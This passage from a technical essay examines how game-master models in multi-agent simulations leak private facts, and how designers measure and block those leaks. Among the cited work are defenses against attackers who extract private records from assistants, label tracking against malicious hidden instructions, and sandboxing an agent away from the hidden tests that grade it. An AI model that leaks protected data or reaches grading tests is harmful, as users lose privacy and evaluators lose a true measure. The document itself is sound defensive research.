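The guessing test is poor at detecting rare, explicit leaks. Suppose the game master names the cheat in 2 percent of observations and otherwise gives no clue. Each observation reveals 0.02 bits on average, but a reader would guess correctly only 51 percent of the time, which establishes a leak of at least 0.0003 bits. A researcher would need about 15,000 guesses for an 80 percent chance of telling 51 percent from 50 at the usual 5 percent significance level. Someone reading 300 observations for explicit statements would have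 a 99.8 percent chance of finding at least one. An audit still needs both methods, because the guessing test is better suited to frequent, faint hints.

If the game master runs on an open-weight model, the researcher can avoid guessing altogether. The program generates observations from both versions in equal numbers and computes how probable the model finds each text under each version's prompt. The leak in bits is the average of

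$$\log_2\frac{2\,P(o\mid h,s)}{P(o\mid h,s)+P(o\mid h,s')},$$

where $s$ is the version that produced the text. A text that is equally probable under both prompts contributes zero, and one that the other version could never have produced contributes one bit. This works directly only if a single prompt determines the observation. If the game master first writes intermediate notes, the researcher has to average over many possible notes. The result also includes differences that no agent would notice, such as a slight preference for semicolons.

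### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose a researcher checks 300 independent observations and finds no leaks. If the true leak rate is $p$, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about 1 percent. The researcher can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the leak rate is no higher than about 1 percent.

That still allows many leaks in a long simulation. In an episode with 40 observations, a rate of 1 percent gives

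$$1-0.99^{40}\approx 33\%,$$

so a third of episodes could contain a leak. Limiting the share of leaky episodes to 5 percent requires about 2,300 clean observations.

These figures assume that the check finds every leak. If it caught only 8 percent of them, as El Yagoubi and colleagues' marker search did, 300 clean observations would put the upper limit on the leak rate at 12 percent instead of 1. At that rate, nearly every 40-observation episode would contain a leak.

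Observations from the same episode aren't independent either. Once the game master has written that people are talking about Ben's catch, the sentence goes into its records and may reappear in later observations for days. Counting whole episodes is therefore safer. Three hundred observations make up only seven or eight episodes, and eight clean episodes would show only that the share of leaky ones is probably below 31 percent. If 59 in a row are clean, the researcher can say with the same confidence that the share is below 5 percent.

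An audit's result applies only to the model, prompt and scenario tested. Zhang found that rearranging a scene could take a model from never using a secret to using it almost every time. Any change to the prefab, model version or memory settings therefore calls for a new audit.

### Measuring what leaks do to the results

Some leaks have no effect. Ana's model may ignore a clue that a trained classifier finds easily, or it may act on one that every judge missed. To measure the effect on outcomes, the researcher can run the simulation in three forms:

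- **Clean run:** each agent receives only text based on facts it may know, which a person or program has checked.
- **Normal run:** the game master works as it would in the actual study.
- **Full-disclosure run:** every agent also receives all the private facts.

In the bay with four fishers, the researcher measures how often Ana accuses the right person. If she is right 33 percent of the time in the clean run, 57 percent in the normal run with the leaked adverb, and 100 percent under full disclosure, the leak has moved the result 36 percent of the way from clean to fully exposed. Zhou and colleagues' separate agents and mind readers are an existing example of these two end points.

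The result of the normal run can fall outside the range of the other two. In the card game where two players guess a color, player 1 did best with a secret look at the card, worse when neither player had seen it, and worst when both had. A researcher who ran only the clean and full-disclosure versions would conclude that the information was slightly harmful to player 1.

Detecting a leak's effect also takes enough runs. With one accusation per run, a study needs about 66 runs per condition for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a rate of 57 percent from one of 33 percent. Distinguishing 38 percent from 33 percent takes about 1,400 per condition, so a study with ten can't show that its leaks are harmless.

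Starting paired runs from the same random seed removes some of the noise. Gao and colleagues played 200 such pairs of Werewolf games to test whether agents benefit from a running table of suspicions. The villagers' side won 20.5 percent of games without the table and 39 percent with it. But only about 21 percent of the agents' actions agreed directly with the table's suggestions, and giving it to the werewolves alone helped the villagers more than giving it to the villagers alone. The difference in outcomes was real, but Gao and colleagues couldn't explain it. They also repeated the experiment under heavy load, because overloaded models fail more often and those failures can look like a change in strategy. A full-disclosure run has longer prompts than a clean one, so its results may differ for similar reasons that have nothing to do with secrets.

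A researcher could easily credit a change in results to what the agents could see when something else caused it, as a case in *The PIMMUR Principles* shows. In an earlier simulation of friendships and rivalries, every agent received the complete map of who liked whom, which no member of a real group would have. The paper replaced the map with group discussions, from which the agents had to work out the relationships. It also varied the agents' personalities and rewrote prompts that gave away the theory being tested. The share of groups that settled into the stable patterns predicted by social balance theory fell from 60.7 to 34.4 percent. When the paper introduced the changes step by step, making the agents interact had almost no effect on its own. Varied personalities lowered the share by 14 points, and the rewritten prompts brought the total fall to 26 points.

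### Two published audits

Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OPENSKILL*, audited a system with a comparable secret. An AI agent writes instructions for itself and tests them on practice problems of its own, without seeing the hidden tests that will grade it later. The audit claims four layers but lists five:

- **Code:** the function that starts the agent accepts the task and its input files, and has no place for the tests or solutions.
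- **Container:** the agent works in a sealed software environment, and the tests are in a folder outside it.
- **Bypass:** the program skips the step that would normally consult the hidden tests.
- **Logs:** a search of the agents' records found no references to the test files.
- **Prompts:** the instructions tell the model to use only the task and its input files.

For the fishers, the equivalent measures would be a function that writes Ana's observations without ever receiving Ben's records, separate storage for each agent's memory, and a search of Ana's observations for Ben's figures. The instruction in the prompt is the weakest of the five measures, since models often state a boundary correctly and then cross it.

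Yan and colleagues admit one exception, which is that a single pass-or-fail result from the hidden tests still influences the system when it asks for harder practice tests. Yet they also write that the system never consults the hidden tests while building instructions. Such a result carries at most one bit, but one bit can fully reveal a secret with two equally likely values. They write elsewhere that the separation depends on separate sessions and prompts rather than on restricted access to files, which is hard to reconcile with the container layer. The log search looked for references to test files, so it would have missed an answer that arrived without the file's name, for example from a web page. A replay with different hidden tests would have covered that case, but the audit doesn't include one.

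*The PIMMUR Principles* applied six checks to 576 simulations from 350 papers. The checks require that agents have varied profiles, really interact and remember what happened. They also require that prompts don't dictate the result, that agents don't recognize the experiment, and that the researcher compares the outcome with data about real people. Only 2.4 percent of the studies passed all six checks, and 91.1 percent clearly failed at least one.

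The recognition check tests for a different kind of leak: whether the agents can tell what the researcher is studying. Six models read the instructions from each simulation and tried to name the experiment, and they succeeded in 65.2 percent of cases. Only 10.5 percent of studies of public goods and shared resources, which include the fishing simulation, passed this check. Ana's model might therefore predict that somebody will overfish simply because it recognizes the type of story. A replay wouldn't detect this, since the prediction would be the same whether Ben or Chloe was the cheat, but recognition could raise the number of accusations in all three kinds of run.

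None of the six checks covers which agent knows which fact. A simulation could pass all of them while its game master told Ana about Ben's bribe every morning. Dave and colleagues covered both problems in their own simulated market by applying the PIMMUR checks and using separate code to control who sees what. Readers can rarely do the same for other people's simulations, because nobody outside a project can replay an observation without the prompts. Many papers don't release their prompts or fully describe their methods, so the PIMMUR team treats its pass rates as upper limits.

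## Keeping private facts out of the generator

A designer can instruct the model that writes observations not to reveal a secret, or can keep the secret out of the model's input. The evidence so far favors keeping it out, but that evidence comes from role-played characters, personal assistants and a simulated search engine. No known study has tested a remedy on a game master that writes to several agents. A game master also can't always do without the secret, because it has to work out what an agent's secret plan leads to.

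### Asking the model to hold back

The simplest remedy is a rule in the prompt. Zhang told the 11 open-weight models that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand. Net use fell by about 20 points, from 82 for unknown languages and 87 for unheard speech, so characters still voiced most of what they had missed. Permitted use also fell by 9 points. In a smaller test, an instruction to preserve knowledge boundaries halved net use for Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B but had no effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

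Another of Zhang's prompts, *list-first*, has the model list only what the character can perceive and understand at that moment, then answer from the list. It cut net use by 65 percent on average. Use of speech that a translator had made understandable fell by 2 points on average, and by 5 when the speech was in Chinese.

The benefit depended on whether the list left out private facts. Four models, including Gemma-4-31B, wrote lists without private facts and then leaked almost nothing. But GLM-4.7-Flash named the hidden object or place in 91 percent of its lists for unknown languages, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 53 percent. Six models listed unheard speech as heard in 39 to 93 percent of cases. Because the model is instructed to use what is in the list, a program or a person would have to check each list before the model continued.

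In *self-filtering*, the model itself reduces the scene to what the character perceives. Zhang compared this method with a written rule on six models and 48 scenes. The table gives net use in points, with permitted use as a percentage in parentheses.

| What the character misses | Whole scene | Whole scene plus a rule | Self-filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech it cannot hear | 57 (90) | 34 (93) | 48 (94) |
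| Speech in a language it doesn't know | 31 (92) | 32 (96) | 2 (63) |
| An action it cannot see | 46 (79) | 27 (97) | 22 (82) |
| A private message to someone else | 57 (94) | 31 (97) | 5 (53) |

Self-filtering nearly stopped two kinds of leak but also removed much of what the character was allowed to know. Qwen3.8-27B's filter returned only "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character understood Japanese, so the character's use of permitted information fell from 86 percent to zero. A game master that filtered like this would hide Ben's offer from Ana but might also hide it from Chloe, who would then have no reason to stay silent.

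### A simulator that reasons about its secret

A model can also reason about what to withhold before it writes. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that Alibaba's Qwen team trained to imitate the environments in which AI agents work, including a search engine. In one experiment, the model wrote search results about invented worlds and had the answer that the searching agent was looking for. Its instructions were to write snippets that "tease information without fully answering", so that the agent would have to open the full pages. This is closer to a game master's job than role-play is, because one model has the hidden facts and writes what another perceives.

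The Qwen team examined 129 of the simulator's reasoning traces, 32 of them from searches. When a query had nothing to do with the answer, the simulator noted the mismatch and reasoned about how to keep the answer out of the results. The team counted 1,347 places where the simulator corrected itself mid-reasoning, but did not report how often an answer reached the results anyway. The traces also came from curated demonstrations. GLM-4.7-Flash's reply about the wallet showed that a model can reason about a boundary and still violate it.

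The behavior of agents trained on the simulator offers some indirect evidence that its snippets did not usually contain the answer. Over the first 60 training steps, these agents went from opening about 2.5 pages per task to 4, while agents trained on a live search engine dropped to 1.5. If the simulated snippets had usually given the answer, agents would have had little reason to open more pages. But these figures would not reveal rare leaks, because an answer leaked once in 50 searches would barely change what an agent learns.

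### What to put in place of a secret

The most effective remedy in Zhang's tests was a *character view*, an input that contains only what one character can perceive. Ordinary code builds it from the scene's access records, leaving events the character can perceive unchanged and reducing the others to whatever the character could still notice.

| Event | What the character view contains |
|---|---|
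| Speech out of earshot | nothing |
| Speech in a language the character doesn't know | the speaker says something in that language |
| An action the character cannot see properly | the person appears to put something away |
| A private message to someone else | the person visibly sends a message |

Across the 11 open-weight models, average net use fell from 60.7 points to zero, and permitted use rose by 0.6 points. In the search test, the hidden fact no longer affected where characters looked. The design almost guarantees the zero, because the replacement text is the same whatever the hidden sentence says, so the model receives identical input in a scene and its twin. Beyond that, the experiment shows that the characters lost nothing they were entitled to use.

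Deleting the hidden event altogether also brought net use to zero in the four models where Zhang tried it. But the characters then reported the noticeable part of the event in only 32 percent of replies, compared with 100 percent under the character view. If Ana sees Ben send Chloe a message the evening before the catch comes in over the limit, she has a legitimate reason to be suspicious. Deleting the message removes that reason, and a researcher would underestimate how well she detects cheats.

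The same approach works for memory. Zhang cites ReverieMem, which tags each fact in a novel with the characters who can see it, so that a search returns only the facts one character can see. Tags like these would keep a search for news of the catch from adding Ben's offer to the prompt for Ana's observation. MENTOR instead keeps a separate memory for each role.

A character view depends on accurate access records, which Zhang's tests take as given. Zhang also needed replacement texts for only four kinds of event. A harbour would need many more, and for each one someone must decide what a bystander could see.

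### Sending a message only to its recipients

Some private facts are words that one agent says to another, so the program can deliver them to the right agents without rewriting them. Sotopia, the environment in which Zhou and colleagues compared separate agents with a single writer, sends everyone the same observation at each turn. That suits a conversation between two people, since each hears everything the other says.

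YS, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended Sotopia to groups of three to five agents in *SOTOPIA-TOM* and found that the shared observation gave agents content they should not see. Each message now has an optional list of recipients. If the list is empty, the program sends the message to everyone. Otherwise, only the listed agents receive it. Code builds a separate observation for each agent at every turn. YS and colleagues report that this eliminates leaks of private messages, but they argue this from the design and give no leak rates for either kind of observation.

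Correct delivery doesn't stop agents from revealing secrets themselves. In one of the 160 scenarios, a personnel officer must help plan layoffs without revealing that a particular employee is on protected leave, but names the employee in the public channel. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o agents committed serious privacy violations at a rate of 9.9 percent. Prompting them to track what the others believe lowered the rate to 2.7 percent.

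A recipient list suits a game master that passes on speech word for word. It helps less when the game master describes events itself, because somebody has to decide who the recipients are and what each can see.

### Stores that no prompt can reach

A designer can also protect private facts where the program stores them. In Dave and colleagues' simulated AI market, no prompt can contain the ground truth, which includes the companies' real capabilities and the hidden weights that determine benchmark scores.

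The ground truth still affects what the actors see. Ordinary code uses it to calculate the scores, and companies gradually estimate the hidden weights from the difference between their expected and actual scores. The harbour's posted total is also calculated from hidden numbers by simple arithmetic, whereas a language model would have to read those numbers to turn them into prose.

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, builds the restriction into the definition of an agent. The setting is compliance work, such as deciding whether an insurer will pay for a drug test. The state is a set of named fields, and each role gets a *slice* containing only the fields its work requires. An agent with role $r$ is a function

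$$\alpha_r:\ \mathrm{Slice}(r)\times\Omega\ \to\ \mathrm{Action}(r).$$

Each agent's function takes that agent's slice of the state and $\Omega$, which stands for outside responses such as a language model's output, and returns a proposed action. The function has no input for another agent's slice or messages. A separate *meta-agent* sees the whole state and decides whether to accept each proposal. For example, two agents might share a budget of $100,000, with one proposing to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Neither can see that together they would overspend, but the meta-agent can, so it accepts only one proposal.

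The guarantee covers only which fields reach an agent, so private facts can still leak through their contents. If Ana's slice of the harbour's state includes a field called "mood on the quay", a model with access to the full state could write there that people are talking about Ben's catch, and Ana's function would still have the correct type. Sterling's meta-agent avoids this problem because it checks proposals against a list of rules and never writes descriptions for the agents. The formal proofs also need independent checking, since Sterling says that a language model generated about 90 percent of the appendix containing them.

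### Labels that follow a secret

*Information-flow control* is a computer security method for tracking secrets as a program combines them. Each piece of data carries a label, and anything the program derives from that data inherits its label's restrictions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual labels, which separate secret from public data and trusted from untrusted data. For a simulated society, the most useful label lists the agents who may read a text.

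Let $R(x)$ be the set of agents who may read text $x$. If a model writes a new text after reading $x_1,\dots,x_k$, only agents who may read all of these may read the result:

$$R(\text{new text})=R(x_1)\cap R(x_2)\cap\dots\cap R(x_k).$$

On the day of the landing, the rule works as follows:

1. Everyone may read the agreement. Only Ben and Chloe may read Ben's action, because it mentions the three boxes he promised her.
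2. The game master reads both and writes an event statement, which therefore gets the label {Ben, Chloe}.
3. The prompt for Ana's observation contains the event statement and the posted total, and the model writes, "The gulls are loud this morning."
4. The new sentence also gets the label {Ben, Chloe}, so the program refuses to send it to Ana.

The program blocks even a sentence about gulls because the label depends only on what the model read. This strictness is useful because a secret can affect even the choice of an unrelated detail. But if the game master reads everyone's secrets before each observation, soon nobody is allowed to read anything under the labels, a problem researchers call *label creep*. The posted total also depends on Ben's landing, so the designer has to declassify the total explicitly.

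*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) tested label tracking on AI agents that might encounter malicious instructions hidden in their data. The agents could still do a wide range of tasks, though they were modestly less useful. The method enforces *explicit secrecy*, which covers data the program copies or combines, but not information that leaks through its decisions, such as whether it writes to Ana at all.

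*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) applies labels to personal assistants that hold private data and deal with people trying to extract it. Code intercepts every outgoing message. If the message might derive from a protected record and the recipient isn't authorized, a separate model receives only the protected records and the draft, and answers SAFE or BLOCKED. An attack in which an outsider asks the assistant to help fill in a shared document leaked 52.2 percent of the sensitive items when an elaborate prompt was the only defense, and 0.5 percent with the interceptor. Across all the attacks tested, the interceptor kept the rate between 0 and 3.3 percent. With it, the assistant completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 percent for the best of the other defenses.

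The proof that no secret escapes does not cover cases where the checking model wrongly answers SAFE. The rest of the system is code, so no prompt can make it skip the check. The experiments tested outsiders trying to obtain medical and other personal records. They did not test a narrator whose adverbs change when Ben is guilty. Shim's checker might well miss such an adverb, since it looks for content that could be derived from a record.

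### One call to resolve, another to write

The game master can't work from Ana's view alone. When Ben lands 16 boxes, the bay loses those fish, the total goes up and Chloe expects her three boxes. Whatever resolves these consequences has to know what Ben did. But the text Ana reads doesn't have to come from the same model call. A designer could divide the work in four steps:

1. A resolving call reads the full state and all the actions, and returns a list of separate facts.
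2. Code stores each fact with the agents who may read it, according to the information structure.
3. Code builds Ana's view from the facts she may read and a fixed replacement text for the noticeable part of each of the others.
4. A writing call receives only that view and Ana's earlier observations, and writes her new observation.

On the day of the landing, the resolving call's facts would reach Ana's writer in this form:

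| Fact | Who may read it | What the call that writes to Ana receives |
|---|---|---|
| Ana lands 10 boxes | Ana | You landed 10 boxes. |
| Ben lands 16 boxes | Ben, Chloe | Ben's boat came in. |
| Chloe lands 10 boxes | Ben, Chloe | Chloe's boat came in. |
| Ben owes Chloe 3 boxes | Ben, Chloe | nothing |
| The total is 36 | everyone | The office has posted a total of 36. |

If Chloe had overfished and bribed Ben instead, the right-hand column would be the same, provided that code lists the facts in a fixed order. The writing call would then receive the same prompt in both cases, so any given sentence would be as likely in one case as in the other. It could still invent a nervous look for Ben, but it would do so just as often if Chloe were the cheat. A researcher can use ordinary code to check that the two prompts match, without sampling hundreds of observations.

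*CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, divides its simulation along similar lines. One module holds the true state of each order and carries out actions. Another plays the customer and receives only the messages, cards and pages that a real customer would see. The agent under test learns about the case only from the customer's messages and its own queries. The module that holds the true state isn't told what the agent should do, and it may not infer a change from the agent's wording. If the agent says it has refunded an order, the order isn't refunded until the agent issues the refund.

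If every agent receives an observation at every step, splitting the calls means that 25 agents need 26 calls per step, where a shared text would take one. That is still far fewer than the 600 needed if a model makes each judgement about who noticed what.

Consistency is a harder problem, because the writing call may invent something false. Suppose it writes, in half of its observations, that Ben's boat is riding high in the water. If Ben has landed 16 boxes, the designer might want a checker with access to the full state to remove the line. But Ana would then read the line only when Ben is innocent. If she starts out thinking Ben and Chloe equally likely to have cheated, a day without the line raises her suspicion of Ben to

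$$\frac{0.5\times1}{0.5\times1+0.5\times0.5}=\frac23.$$

The checker would have leaked the secret by correcting a mistake. A model that answers BLOCKED can also leak a secret if Ana notices that an expected observation is missing. To avoid this, the checker should see only Ana's view and remove any claim about another agent that the view doesn't support. It would then remove the line about Ben's boat every day, whoever had cheated. If Ana should be able to see how low the boat sits, her view should include that fact.

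### Where the split fails

**Access records written by a model.** The method protects Ben's offer only if the record of who heard it is right. If a model wrongly records that Ana overheard him, code will put the offer in her view and the writing call will report it to her. Zhang asked four models whether a character could perceive an event when the scene explicitly marked the answer. They wrongly answered yes for 38 of 3,072 hidden events and no for 89 of 3,072 perceptible ones. Nemotron-3-Nano gave 37 of the 38 wrong yes answers, all about unheard speech. Deciding from a prose description whether Ana stood close enough to hear is probably harder than reading these explicit markings.

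The decision about whether an agent notices something can also depend on the secret. A model may think Ana is more likely to have noticed two people talking if it knows they were arranging a bribe, because in stories somebody usually does notice. The designer can avoid this by leaving out what was said and asking only whether Ana, at the scales, can hear Ben speaking quietly to Chloe at the far end of the quay. Where code tracks positions and distances, it can answer without a model. When neither method gives a clear answer, treating the fact as private risks less damage, although Ana may then miss something she should have known.

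Concordia's event statements are free text, so one sentence can mix Ben's landing with his private arrangement with Chloe. A single label for who may see the sentence can't cover both facts. If Ana receives the whole sentence, the arrangement leaks, and if only Ben and Chloe receive it, Ana doesn't learn that the boat came in.

The resolving call has to separate public facts from private ones with all the secrets in its prompt. It could list "people are talking about Ben's catch" as a fact that everyone may read. The label rule would flag this because the call read Ben's landing, but it would flag every other fact from that call too. Somebody then has to decide which facts are safe to release, and the models that briefed several roles in *PerspectiveGap* were poor at this kind of sorting.

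Designers can limit leaks by restricting what the resolving call may return. Public facts could be numbers calculated by code, or choices from a fixed list such as "Ben's boat came in" and "Ben's boat stayed out". Agents could also divide each action into what they say aloud, what they visibly do and what they privately intend, and send only the first two to the game master. The game master needs no more than that for most events, since a catch of 16 boxes reduces the fish in the bay by the same amount whatever Ben was thinking.

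The game master can't resolve some actions without knowing the intention behind them. If Ben chats with the harbour clerk so that Chloe can alter the ledger, the resolving call must receive the plan to decide whether the trick works. A fixed list of public descriptions is unlikely to cover an event that the designer never anticipated, so the safest default is a general replacement text, such as "Ben talked to the clerk". Ana would then know that they talked, but she might miss a detail that an attentive bystander would have noticed.
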